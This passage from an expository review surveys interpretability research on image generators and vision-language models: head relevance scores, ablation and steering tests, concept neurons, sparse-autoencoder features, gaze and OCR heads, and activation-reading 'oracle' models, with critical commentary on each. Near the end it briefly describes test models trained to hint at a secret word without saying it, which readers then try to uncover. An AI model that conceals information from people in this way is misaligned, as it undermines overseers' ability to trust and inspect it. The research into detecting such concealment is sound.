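5. Repeat this for 2,100 prompts. About half name an ImageNet class, and the rest come from a website that collects prompts.
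6. For each concept, scale the votes from the 128 heads so that they add up to 128.

The 128 numbers for a concept are its head relevance vector. A head with a score of 1 has average relevance to that concept, and a head with a score of 3 is three times as relevant. The 34 example words are used only for measurement and do not affect the picture.

Each head contributes 105,000 votes, one for each of the 50 steps in each of 2,100 pictures. Park and colleagues count votes instead of adding up the weights because query-key comparisons produce numbers up to 8.1 times larger in some heads than in others. A head with large numbers gives nearly all its weight to one word, while a head with small numbers spreads it almost evenly, so heads with large numbers would dominate the scores if the weights were added up.

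Voting discards the margin, though. A head that gives "Material" 0.031 and "Animals" 0.030 casts the same vote as one that gives them 0.90 and 0.01. Heads also cannot abstain, so a head whose function is unrelated to the 34 concepts still casts 105,000 votes. Step 6 can then make weak evidence look strong, because it scales each concept's votes to the same total of 128, even when the concept hardly ever wins.

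The result could also depend on which concepts compete. Adding "Tableware" as a 35th concept hardly changed the scores for the other 34, which suggests that small changes to the list matter little. Like a fixed vocabulary of labels, though, the method can't discover a concept that nobody supplied. Because the votes depend only on queries and keys, they measure which words a head would attend to, not how the head affects the picture.

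### Weakening heads in order of relevance

Park and colleagues tested the heads' effect on the picture by weakening them one after another, starting with either the most or the least relevant. If the relevance scores are right, the concept should disappear sooner when the most relevant heads are weakened first. They weakened a head by multiplying its attention weights for the meaningful words of the prompt by −2 at every denoising step.

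Weakening the 11 heads most relevant to "Material" removed the copper look from a picture of a copper object. When the least relevant heads were weakened first, copper remained visible until 71 heads had been weakened. The difference was similar in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model with about 1,300 cross-attention heads. A sofa disappeared after 211 heads when the most relevant were weakened first, and remained until 711 when the least relevant were weakened first.

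For a broader test, they used a CLIP model to measure how similar the pictures were to the concept's words as the weakening progressed. This gives one curve for each order, and the area between the two curves shows how much the order matters. A random order should give an area of about zero on average, because it is as likely to come out one way round as the other. The researchers tried three random orders for each of six concepts:

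| Concept | Relevance order | Average of random orders | Highest random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 | 5.85 |
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 0.27 | 4.29 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | 1.96 | 8.38 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| Color | 7.33 | 0.04 | 5.33 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 | 3.02 |

The relevance order had the largest area for all six concepts, averaging 10.12, compared with 0.62 for the random orders. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about what the heads do. The evidence is weaker for single concepts. For "Material", the concept in the copper example, one of only three random orders came close to the relevance order.

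Multiplying the weights by −2 is a stronger intervention than "weakening" suggests. If a head gives a word the weight a and copies the content v, the word contributes av to the head's output. Deleting that contribution changes the output by −av. Multiplying the weight by −2 turns the contribution into −2av, a change of −3av. It also makes the attention weights negative, which they never are in normal use.

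In the two examples where the researchers varied the factor, weakening worked well with factors below 0, and the effect grew as the factor fell further. A picture may therefore keep its copper look when the 11 heads merely stop contributing to it, if other heads supply enough. The experiment tests whether these heads can push copper out of the picture. Showing that the picture depends on them would require a test that only removes their contribution.

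General damage to the model doesn't explain the difference between the two orders, since both use the same factor. But it can distort the CLIP curves, because CLIP's similarity to "copper" can fall either when the material changes or when the whole object becomes hard to recognise. Some examples help separate these cases. For the prompt "a plastic car melting", the researchers added a concept for physical and chemical processes. Weakening the heads for that concept removed the melting before the car, while weakening the heads for vehicles removed the car before the melting. These opposite effects are hard to explain by general damage, although this is a single prompt.

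For other concepts, the test failed or was impossible. Stable Diffusion XL drew facial expressions correctly, but weakening the heads in either order did not meaningfully change them. Park and colleagues suspect that their ten example words for expressions were too broad. The test was impossible for object counts and lighting because the model did not reliably draw them correctly in the first place.

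### Correcting misread words

The scores can also change how the model reads an ambiguous word. Asked for "a vase in lavender color", Stable Diffusion often adds lavender flowers. Park and colleagues multiplied each head's attention weights for the word "lavender" by

2 × (score for the wanted concept) − 1 × (score for the unwanted concept)

with "Color" as the wanted concept and "Plants" as the unwanted one. A head that scores 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants gets a factor of 5.5, while a head with the reverse scores gets −2. If the two scores are both 1, the factor is 1 and nothing changes.

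The researchers generated ten pictures for each of ten prompts that the model often misreads, and 36 people counted how many pictures showed the intended meaning without the other meaning. The share of misread pictures fell from 63.0 to 15.9 per cent. The result doesn't depend on CLIP to judge the pictures, and the researchers had predicted this specific change from the scores.

The researchers chose prompts that cause errors, so the 63.0 per cent is not a typical error rate. Seven of the ten prompts used the name of a plant or fruit as a colour, so the test was narrower than the number of prompts suggests. For "a single rusted nut", the method removed the edible nut but did not produce the metal one. The researchers compared the results with the unmodified model, but shuffling the same factors among the heads would have tested more directly whether it matters which head gets which factor.

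Large factors can also have side effects. With Stable Diffusion XL, the method kept flowers out of the pictures for "a rose-colored vase" but tended to spread the rose colour over most of the picture. Park and colleagues suspect that the scaling in step 6 is the cause, because the scores for a concept now add up to 1,300 and some heads may get very large values.

### Selecting heads for the attention maps

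If heads differ in what they read, a map from a few relevant heads might outline an object better than DAAM's map. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tested this with the 30 of Stable Diffusion's 128 heads that scored highest for "Animals". They generated 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal and used a segmentation model's outlines as the correct ones. When the fraction for marking a position was 0.4, the average IoU was 0.777 for the selected heads, 0.754 for all heads and 0.617 for the 30 least relevant heads.

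The gap between the most and least relevant heads is clear, but the gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads selected. The score with 20 heads was below DAAM's at all three fractions the team tried, while the score with 40 was above DAAM's at two of them and below it at the third. The team also chose to use 30 heads based on the same 100 pictures, which favours its method.

DAAM's sum can hide differences between heads. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse, and DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The map from the 30 heads most relevant to "Animals" covered only the animal, while the map from the 30 most relevant to "Electronics" covered only the computer mouse. The model had apparently processed the word in both senses at once, through different heads. A natural next test would be to switch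 off one group of heads and see whether only one of the two mice disappeared.

### Weights that make a subject appear

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that correspond to one particular subject, such as somebody's cat, rather than to a general concept. They call these parts "concept neurons", although each is a single weight in the attention layers rather than an activation.

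The method starts from a few photographs of the subject, usually three to five, and a loss L that measures how badly the model reconstructs them when the prompt contains a made-up name for the subject. The loss also includes a penalty for forgetting how other members of the category look. If θ is one of the weights, shrinking it by a small fraction ε changes the loss to about

L − ε · θ · (∂L/∂θ)

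so shrinking helps whenever θ · (∂L/∂θ) is positive. Suppose the derivative is 2. Shrinking a weight of 0.4 by a tenth lowers the loss by 0.08, while shrinking a weight of −0.4 by a tenth raises it by 0.08. Because a derivative describes only small changes, the method checks this product at several values as it gradually shrinks the weight. It then sets the weights with a large enough total to zero.

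For a single subject, about 1.3 per cent of the weights in these layers met the criterion. After the researchers set these weights to zero, the subject's outline appeared in the attention map for its made-up name, and the model drew the subject in new settings. Zeroing the weights for both a cat and a wooden pot let the model draw the two in one picture. According to CLIP-based scores, the pictures of single subjects matched the prompt slightly better than those from three other methods, but two of those methods produced a closer likeness to the subject.

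Switching off these weights made the subject appear, whereas switching off tree units in GANs removed the trees. It would therefore be misleading to say that the weights store the subject. The model was trained on general pictures, which probably didn't include this cat. The photographs supplied the information, and the method used it to choose which weights to delete, much as ordinary training uses photographs to adjust weights. Liu and colleagues found that fully adjusting the chosen weights worked about as well as setting them to zero. The results show that a small set of deletions is enough to add a subject, but they give little reason to label any one weight "cat".

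### Features in place of units

Sparse autoencoders offer a possible way around units with several meanings, because a researcher can intervene on a learned feature instead. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion v1.4. At each position, they took the vector x that a cross-attention block adds to the running sum and approximated it as

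x ≈ b + Σ z_c f_c

where b is a constant vector, f_c is the fixed direction of feature c, and z_c is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features. They trained separate autoencoders for three blocks at the beginning, middle and end of denoising, because a feature that is useful at one stage may not be at another.

To label features, Tinaz and colleagues ran generated pictures through automatic tools that name and outline objects. Each feature's label lists the objects whose outlines overlap enough with the places where the feature is active. This resembles the matching step for GAN units, but with a more open vocabulary. The labels describe where features are active, not what effects they have, so the researchers then tested the effects by intervening. To move the apples in "an apple in a basket" to one corner of the picture, they added the directions of the apple features to the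 activations in that corner and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a style feature's direction at every position. The same strength did not work equally well for all objects, so they scaled it to the size of the local activations.

The effects depended on the stage of denoising. Early interventions could change the layout of the picture. Interventions in the middle stage could change the style but not the layout, and those at the end could change only fine details of texture. The team could also predict roughly where objects would be from the features active during the first step, when the model's estimate of the final picture showed nothing recognisable.

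This seems to conflict with a finding by Park and colleagues about head relevance vectors. They calculated a separate vector for each concept at each of the 50 steps, and the vectors clustered by concept, not by step. They also found almost no difference between steps when they averaged the vectors over all concepts, but this is weak evidence because each head contributes one vote per picture at every step, so the averages before scaling would be identical whatever the heads did.

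Both findings can hold, because the votes measure what a head reads, while the interventions measure what can still change in the picture. A head may read words for shapes throughout denoising, but once the layout has settled, altering what the head copies would no longer move an object. Testing the head only at that stage would wrongly suggest that it had no part in the layout.

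## Heads and neurons in vision-language models that write text

CLIP cannot generate text, so researchers had to assemble pools of words and sentences from which to label its heads and neurons. A generative vision-language model already has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that can supply the labels. The model scores each token by comparing the final running sum with that token's learned vector. A researcher can compare the contribution of one head or neuron with the same vectors to see which tokens it makes more likely.

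### Projecting a unit onto the vocabulary

If a neuron has activation z and outgoing weights w, its contribution to the score of token v, in the version used by Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, is

c(v) = z · (w · uᵥ)

where uᵥ is the token's vector. Suppose that w · uᵥ is 0.3 for "snow", 0.2 for "ski" and −0.1 for "beach". An activation of 2 then adds 0.6 to the score of "snow" and 0.4 to that of "ski", and takes 0.2 from "beach". The dot products depend only on the trained weights, so the order of the tokens is the same for every picture that gives the neuron a positive activation. A head's output can point in many directions, so researchers have to project it separately for each picture. They call this projection the logit lens.

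Labels of this kind describe only what a component contributes directly to the output. Choosing labels from the model's vocabulary is also difficult because some words have no token of their own. LLaVA, a widely studied open vision-language model, splits "doughnuts" into "d", "ough", "n" and "uts", so no single token matches a neuron that promotes doughnuts. Wang and colleagues handle this by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in the correct answer.

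Later heads may also not use a neuron's output. To account for this, Wang and colleagues first find the heads that matter for a task by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measuring how far performance drops. They then alter the most important heads and rank neurons by how much each one's contribution to the correct answer falls. They report that, on four tasks and two models, this ranking was better than earlier ones at finding the neurons a task depends on. The method doesn't describe the neurons in words.

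An early study of such neurons, by Schwettmann and colleagues in 2023, used a frozen language model trained only on text. A linear layer connected it to an image encoder that had learned from pictures without labels. According to the summary in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), visual information was turned into words deeper in the language model, by "multimodal neurons", rather than in the linear layer or the early layers. These neurons responded systematically to particular visual concepts. Interventions showed that they also had a causal effect on the captions, which is evidence for more than a claim about when they activate. For a label such as "horse", the decisive result would be that switching off the neuron removes the word "horse" from the caption and leaves the rest unchanged.

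### Explaining neurons and simulating their activations

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons from their activations, without using the vocabulary. They adapted a procedure that had used GPT-4 to explain neurons in a text-only model, and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, whose language model has 352,256 neurons. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through LLaVA and kept the 50 examples that most activated each neuron.

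Each neuron processes both image patches and text tokens, so the researchers first sorted the neurons by what activates them. With activations scaled from 0 to 10, an example counted as visual if more than four patches exceeded 2 and as textual if more than two tokens exceeded 3, so it could be both or neither. About 5.4 per cent of neurons were visual in more than 80 per cent of their examples, 14.2 per cent were textual, 5.5 per cent were both (multimodal) and 5.7 per cent were neither. The remaining neurons, roughly 69 per cent, had no clear type. These percentages depend on the cutoffs.

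Multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers, which fits the finding of Schwettmann and colleagues. These neurons usually responded to matching content in pictures and text. One was active on pictured doughnuts and the word for them, and another on pictured zebras and words such as "walking" and "running". One text neuron was active on the first word of each sentence.

The labels came from a three-step procedure.

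1. An explainer, GPT-4o, sees five of the neuron's top 20 examples. The inactive parts of each picture are covered, and each text token comes with its activation. GPT-4o writes one sentence about what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator predicts the activations on five other examples from the top 20, using only the label. For text, GPT-4o predicts a number for each token. For pictures, a segmentation model outlines whatever the label names, and the patches inside the outline get 1 and the others 0.
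3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. For multimodal neurons, it is the average of the scores for pictures and text.

Covering the parts of each picture where the neuron was inactive helped GPT-4o label neurons. It labelled one neuron "things related to indoor settings or rooms" from the original pictures and "things related to lamps" from the partly covered ones.

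The researchers scored 800 clear cases of each type. As a comparison, they had GPT-4o write labels from five random examples instead of top ones:

| Neurons | Labels from top examples | Labels from random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

Xu and colleagues describe the labels as accurate, and the examples they show support this, but the scores are much less encouraging. A correlation of 0.160 accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation in activation, and for visual neurons, using the right pictures improved the score by only 0.02. The simulator may be partly responsible, because it cannot outline "walking" and can assign only two levels of activation. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong. It is also hard to detect a label that is too broad, because all the test examples came from the neuron's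 top 20, so even a high score wouldn't prove that a label is right.

In the study's only intervention, Xu and colleagues removed 14.6 per cent of all neurons, chosen because they were active on neither pictures nor text. They suspect that such neurons are redundant. Accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 65.6 to 58.9 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent when the same number of neurons were removed at random. The inactive neurons therefore matter less than average, but they still contribute a good part of the model's ability, and a method that starts from strong activations can reveal little about them.

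### Heads that follow the description

When a model describes a picture, it has to get information about one thing after another. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads whose attention follows this order. They used comic strips of six panels in a row, which make it clear which part of the picture a sentence is about. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has 1,152 heads in its language model.

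For each strip, they asked what was happening in the first panel, then in the second, and so on, and recorded how much attention each head paid to each panel just before the answer. If Aₖₖ is the attention on panel k when the question is about panel k, then

gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ + A₅₅ + A₆₆) / 6

averaged over 500 strips. The 100 heads with the highest scores, 8.7 per cent of the total, are the "gaze heads".

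As Gandikota and Bau intended, the score is higher both when a head follows the question and when it puts more attention on the picture. A head that ignores the question can therefore outscore one that follows it. A head that always spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over the six panels scores 0.15, while a head that puts 0.1 on the correct panel and nothing on the others scores only 0.1, although it follows the question perfectly. Only a score above 1/6 guarantees that a head follows the question to some degree, because the six terms averaged in the score add up to at most 1 for a head that ignores it.

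The researchers also let the model describe whole strips freely. The 100 heads attended to the first panel while the model described it, shifted to the second within a few tokens of the description doing so, and so on to the end. A hundred other heads did not do this.

To find out whether the heads influence the description, Gandikota and Bau forced them to attend to a chosen panel. Before the model calculated the attention weights, they added a huge number to the scores of that panel's patches and subtracted it from the scores of all other patches. They asked the model what the main event in the strip was, and another model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer fitted best. In 3,000 trials on 500 new strips, the answer fitted the chosen panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance and 14.6 per cent when they redirected 100 other heads.

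When the intervention was applied to the top five heads, the answer fitted the chosen panel 36 per cent of the time. Accuracy peaked at 100 heads and fell to 0.9 per cent with all 1,152, because the model wrote nonsense. The large boost for one panel probably explains this collapse. It takes nearly all of a head's attention away from the words as well as from the other panels, and if this happens in every head, the model can no longer use the question or its own text.

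Within these limits, the control was flexible. When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens, the model finished its sentence and moved on to the new panel, though it still numbered the panels "1, 2, 3" as if reading them in order. In ordinary photographs, redirecting the heads to one object made the model name that object in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent when other heads were redirected.

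The effect does not occur in every model. The best result was between 60 and 75 per cent in most other models of the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL families, but 39 per cent or less in two LLaVA models and 8.3 per cent in Bunny. In LLaVA and Bunny, the image encoder stayed frozen while the language model learned to use it, whereas in the others the two were trained together. Gandikota and Bau suggest that this difference explains the results, but the models also differ in other ways.

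### Heads that read text and much else

Another way to find heads with a clear function is to start with a task that has only one correct word. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, printed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. (OCR, or optical character recognition, means reading text in images.) For each head, they projected its output onto the vocabulary just before the answer and recorded the probability of the printed word. When they mean-ablated the top 10 per cent of heads, the models could no longer do the task. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen late-layer heads did less damage.

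The label "reads text" is too narrow for these heads. In a picture of a mouse with a subtitle, the two top heads of the smallest model attended to the subtitle when the model was asked for the text, but to the mouse when it was asked for the animal. The researchers then redirected the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B to patches without text. When they directed the heads to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". A study that used only pictures of words would not have shown that these heads also respond to objects.

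Since these heads put image content into words, the team turned them into a tool for labelling any image patch. If a head attends fully to a vector a, it outputs W_O W_V a, where W_V and W_O are the matrices with which the head reads and writes. Adding up these products over the selected heads gives one matrix,

L = Σ W_O W_V

and projecting La onto the vocabulary gives the words for a. This works on a patch from any layer. Even before the first layer of the language model, it returned words such as "cloud" for a patch of clouds, whereas projecting the patch directly gave mostly noise.

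This result qualifies the earlier finding that the translation into words happens deep in the language model. In the models that Feucht and colleagues examined, information that can be put into words is already present at the start of the language model, although the ordinary projection does not reveal it. The studies also used different models, and the language model that Schwettmann and colleagues used had never been trained to take images as input.

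The words were more useful for detecting objects in a picture than for locating them. At nearly every layer, they could be used to distinguish photographs with a given object from those without it. But when they were used to outline objects, the mean intersection over union was 0.190 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.161 for the direct projection and 0.167 for a matrix built from random heads.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers ran the matrix backwards. For a word with vector u, they computed v = L⁺u, where L⁺ is an approximate inverse of L that ignores its weakest directions. They then replaced one concept with another in every image patch and every layer:

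new a = a − λ v_old + αλ v_new, with λ = (a · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

Here λ measures how much of the old concept the patch contains, so patches without it hardly change. After the team replaced "ant" with "iPod", the smallest model described "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to resemble a classic car. This description accounted for the wheels and driver still in the picture. In 256 random pictures, edits made with L worked better than edits directly with the word vectors.

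These edits show that the model's descriptions respond to the directions that the heads read. But the new concept had to be added more strongly than the old one was present. In the ant and tractor examples α was 4, so if a patch contained 3 units of "ant", the edit removed those and added 12 units of "iPod". Even then, the model described the iPod as having a glossy, reddish-brown finish, so some information about the ant's look survived. The edits also changed the patches rather than the heads, so any other head that reads the same directions would have received the new concept too. The evidence that these particular heads matter therefore comes from the removal experiment, which tested only the transcription of words.

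### Removing heads one at a time

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested whether a few heads carry the content of a picture to the text, in which case removing one of them should noticeably worsen the answer. They asked the model to name the main object in a photograph, and cut off one head at a time from the picture by replacing what it reads there with an average. In LLaVA 1.5, for 80 per cent of the photographs, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the change in the answer's score.

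The researchers suspected that other heads make up for the missing one, as in the self-repair seen in language models. They therefore cut off many random groups of heads and fitted a linear formula to the results:

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + b

where xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if not. The coefficient θₕ is the head's estimated contribution. They call this head attribution.

Suppose two heads carry the same information and either is enough, so the score is 0 if both are removed and 1 otherwise. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time would miss both. But if all four combinations of intact and removed heads are equally common, the score averages 1 when a given head is intact and 0.5 when it is removed, so the formula gives each head a coefficient of 0.5. The formula is still only an approximation, since it predicts 1.25 with both heads and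 0.25 with neither, when the true scores are 1 and 0. On ten real models, it explained more than 77 per cent of the variation in the score on average.

Head attribution also showed that the models have spare capacity, because a set of heads can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. A fairly small set was enough to restore 80 per cent of the score when all the other heads were cut off. Bringing the score below 20 per cent required cutting off many more heads, and the gap between the two numbers of heads widened in larger models.

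Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and how much it attends to the picture. As with the attention maps for diffusion models, attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes. This makes the redirection experiment more important evidence than the gaze score, though it doesn't refute the score, which measures whether attention moves with the question.

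### How much depends on the search

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined methods for finding such heads. They varied three choices in a score like the gaze score. The question asked about either a numbered panel or a named thing ("Find the truck."). The attention came from the last position before the answer, the words of the question or the answer itself. The pictures were either comics or photographs. Combining these choices gave 12 versions of the score, including the gaze score. For each version, they took the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B.

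Searches on two halves of the same data had 96 to 99 of their 100 heads in common. The median overlap was 84 heads when the pictures changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when the position from which the attention came changed. Which 100 heads are identified as the ones for looking at things therefore depends on how the researchers searched for them.

Kadir and Sonntag then gave all 12 sets the same two tests. The steering test used four photographs in a grid and a question with four possible answers, each tied to one photograph. With c as the correct answer,

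steering score = P(c when the heads attend to the correct photograph) − P(c when they attend to a wrong one)

If the probability of the correct answer is 0.7 in one case and 0.5 in the other, the score is 0.2. The necessity test blocked the heads' access to a picture and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop for an unrelated picture. The researchers compared each set of heads with at least 20 random sets from the same layers.

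None of the 12 sets of heads steered the model significantly better than random heads. Scores for the random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with one random set means little. Gandikota and Bau's released code uses a single random set as its baseline. Heads found with the gaze score had a steering score of −0.003 when the search used comics and 0.159 when it used photographs.

Kadir and Sonntag's results are not enough to conclude that redirecting gaze heads worked by luck. They used a different layout and measured probabilities instead of free descriptions, and random heads had failed on the comics no matter how many were used. On a broader set of 11 tasks, heads found with the gaze score steered slightly better than random ones (0.139 against 0.102). A small trial also suggested that several sets of heads stand out more clearly when the boost is weaker. The huge boost may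 be part of the problem, because it puts any head into a state that never occurs in normal use.

The necessity test separated the sets much better. The probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12 without the heads found from the words of a "find" question, while cutting off random heads or those found with the gaze score had practically no effect. When the important heads could not read the picture from the positions of the question and the answer options, the drop was 0.140, but there was none when they could not read it from the last position. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, heads found from the last position were as necessary as the others.

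Kadir and Sonntag recommend comparing any set of heads with many random sets. Their results also affect what a name like "gaze heads" can mean, because in their main model, manipulating these heads can influence an answer, but the model still works without them.

### Finding, carrying, reading and naming

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) broke the task into steps, which helped explain why the model gets by without them. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips in which every panel contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They ran the model on two strips with different questions, copied one activation from the first run into the second, and looked at the answer.

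They chose the strips so that each possible content of the activation would lead to a different letter. If the activation holds a place, such as panel 5, the model answers with the letter in panel 5 of the second strip. If it holds the request for a heart, the model answers with the letter inside the second strip's heart. If it holds the finished answer, the model repeats the letter from the first strip. This test is more specific than removing a head, which shows that the head matters but not what it carries.

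The researchers ranked the heads by their effect on the expected letter and tested the top-ranked ones together on 500 new pairs. For the last row of the table, they used questions about coloured shapes, asked in four languages.

| Heads | Number | Layers | What they do | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 16 | 15–21 | find the panel with the named shape | 85.9% |
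| Relay | 16 | mostly 19–23 | carry its place to where the answer starts | 87.5% |
| Gaze | 32 | 19–34 | read the content of that panel | 74.0% |
| Language | 16 | 19–35 | set the language of the answer | 95.3% |

Copying activations from the same number of random heads, instead of from the binding, gaze or language heads, changed at most 0.1 per cent of answers in the predicted way. These controls had much smaller effects than those in the steering test, probably because the model produces the copied activations in normal use.

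On this account, the binding heads, not the gaze heads, select the panel. They do so while the model processes the word "star", and the gaze heads then follow their pointer. When the researchers copied a new pointer but held the gaze heads' queries (the vectors that determine where they attend) at their old values, the model kept its original answer in 98.4 per cent of cases. Gandikota and Bau's redirection overrode this pointer, so it showed what happens when the experimenters, rather than the model, select the panel.

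The gaze heads are also replaceable. When they were blocked from attending to the picture, 88.2 per cent of answers were still correct, because positions between the shape's name and the answer had also read the letter. With both routes blocked, only 2.6 per cent were correct. The first result fits the necessity test, in which the model could do without reading the picture from the last position.

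Kim's group found that image information entered at the marker that opens the model's reply and at the last position, with almost none entering at the words of the question. The two results need not conflict, because "What is the main object in the image?" names nothing specific for a head to locate, while a question about a star does. Which heads matter, and at which word, seems to depend on the question.

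Of the 32 gaze heads in this study, 23 are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had found from attention. Copying the queries of the 32 changed 74.0 per cent of answers as predicted, compared with 64.2 per cent for the 100. However, the search for letters is narrow, and searches for a shape or a drawn object returned partly different heads.

Binding heads have a second function, which a label like "finds the named shape" leaves out. If several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters one by one and has to keep track of its position in the strip. At each letter the model has written, largely the same heads find the panel that the letter came from. By the following comma, the model represents how far it has got, such as "done up to panel 4", and it continues with the next matching panel. In one test, the researchers swapped two letters in the picture that these heads read, so that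 the last written letter seemed to come from one panel further right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2 per cent of cases, and never did so when they made the same change to random heads. Because the function of such a head depends on the word it is processing, a single label may not be enough to describe it.

The language heads show a limit of using vocabulary tokens as labels. When Gandikota and colleagues projected the gaze heads' output onto the vocabulary, the top tokens were English or Chinese even if the question was in French or German. When they copied this output from a run in another language, the shape that the model named changed in 82.0 per cent of cases, but the language never did. A gaze head whose output projects to "circle" therefore contributes the concept of a circle, which the model may then write as "cercle".

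## Language models trained to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations

A single label may not fit units like the binding heads. Instead of labelling units one at a time, some researchers train a language model, called the reader here, to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them. This method doesn't need a prepared list of concepts, and researchers can ask a different question each time. The drawback is that the answer comes from another large network and may be a guess.

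### Questions about a language model's activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train vision-language models on questions about pictures. For example, the model under study is instructed to talk like a pirate, and the fine-tuned model has to name the conversational style from the resulting activations.

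Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some asked about such instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The reader's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the method adds an activation vector v to each placeholder's vector h:

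new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The method scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the method divides v by 20.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the readers on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The readers identified the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's activations. They also made frequent wrong guesses, and they were not trained to express uncertainty. In a post about *Activation Oracles*, the team calls the approach "non-mechanistic" because the readers give an answer without showing which computation produced it.

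A correct answer doesn't prove that the activations contained it, because the language model reading the activations may have recovered only the input text from them and worked out the answer with its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader given the activations answered 64 per cent correctly on average, as did the same kind of language model given only the text.

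The researchers then trained the model under study on made-up facts about fictional people, which were not in the reader's training data. The reader answered none of the questions about these facts correctly. When the researchers trained the reader on such facts instead, it answered between 12 and 45 per cent of the questions correctly, although the activations of the model under study could not have contained the facts. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

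Karvonen's team ran a similar test with their more broadly trained readers. For the open models, accuracy was about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without training, so the readers did extract a little that was not in the text. Repeating a question can also help to identify guesses. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but fewer than a fifth of cases met that threshold.

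### A reader for Stable Diffusion

Yamamoto and colleagues adapted the method to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, answers questions about the final picture from activations recorded while Stable Diffusion is still generating it.

1. Generate one picture from each of 500,000 prompts. At denoising steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, record the running sum at every image position after three of the 24 transformer blocks.
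2. Use a small convolutional network to condense the 1,024 positions, a grid of 32 by 32, into a grid of 8 by 8.
3. Put the resulting 64 vectors in place of 64 placeholder tokens in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, scaled to the placeholders' length, and add the question.
4. Train the convolutional network, together with a small set of extra weights in Llama, to produce the correct answer.

The language model's input is the state of the whole image after a block. All earlier heads and neurons have contributed to that state, so an answer such as "a red door" doesn't describe any single unit.

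GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that accepts images, wrote about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. For each picture, it wrote two pairs about things the prompt specifies, such as what a person is repairing, and three about things the prompt leaves open. For example, one pair for the prompt "capital letter a" gives the letter's colour as dark green. To remove questions with obvious answers, the team gave many of them to GPT-5.6 Luna without the prompt or the picture, and discarded nearly 89,000 pairs whose answers it guessed with enough confidence.

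The team trained a separate reader for each of the three steps, and each reader took about nine days to train on one graphics processor. Each was most accurate at or near its own step and less accurate at distant ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists a similar limitation of LatentQA for text-only models, where the learned translation may not generalise.

### What the controls rule out

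The researchers tested the readers on 1,000 new pictures, with 3,000 questions of each type. These are the accuracies at step 6, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge:

| Input besides the question | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from other pictures | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Partly denoised picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

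The first row shows how often the reader can guess the answer from the question alone. Despite the filter, it can guess more than a third of the details that are not in the prompt, so the 66.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

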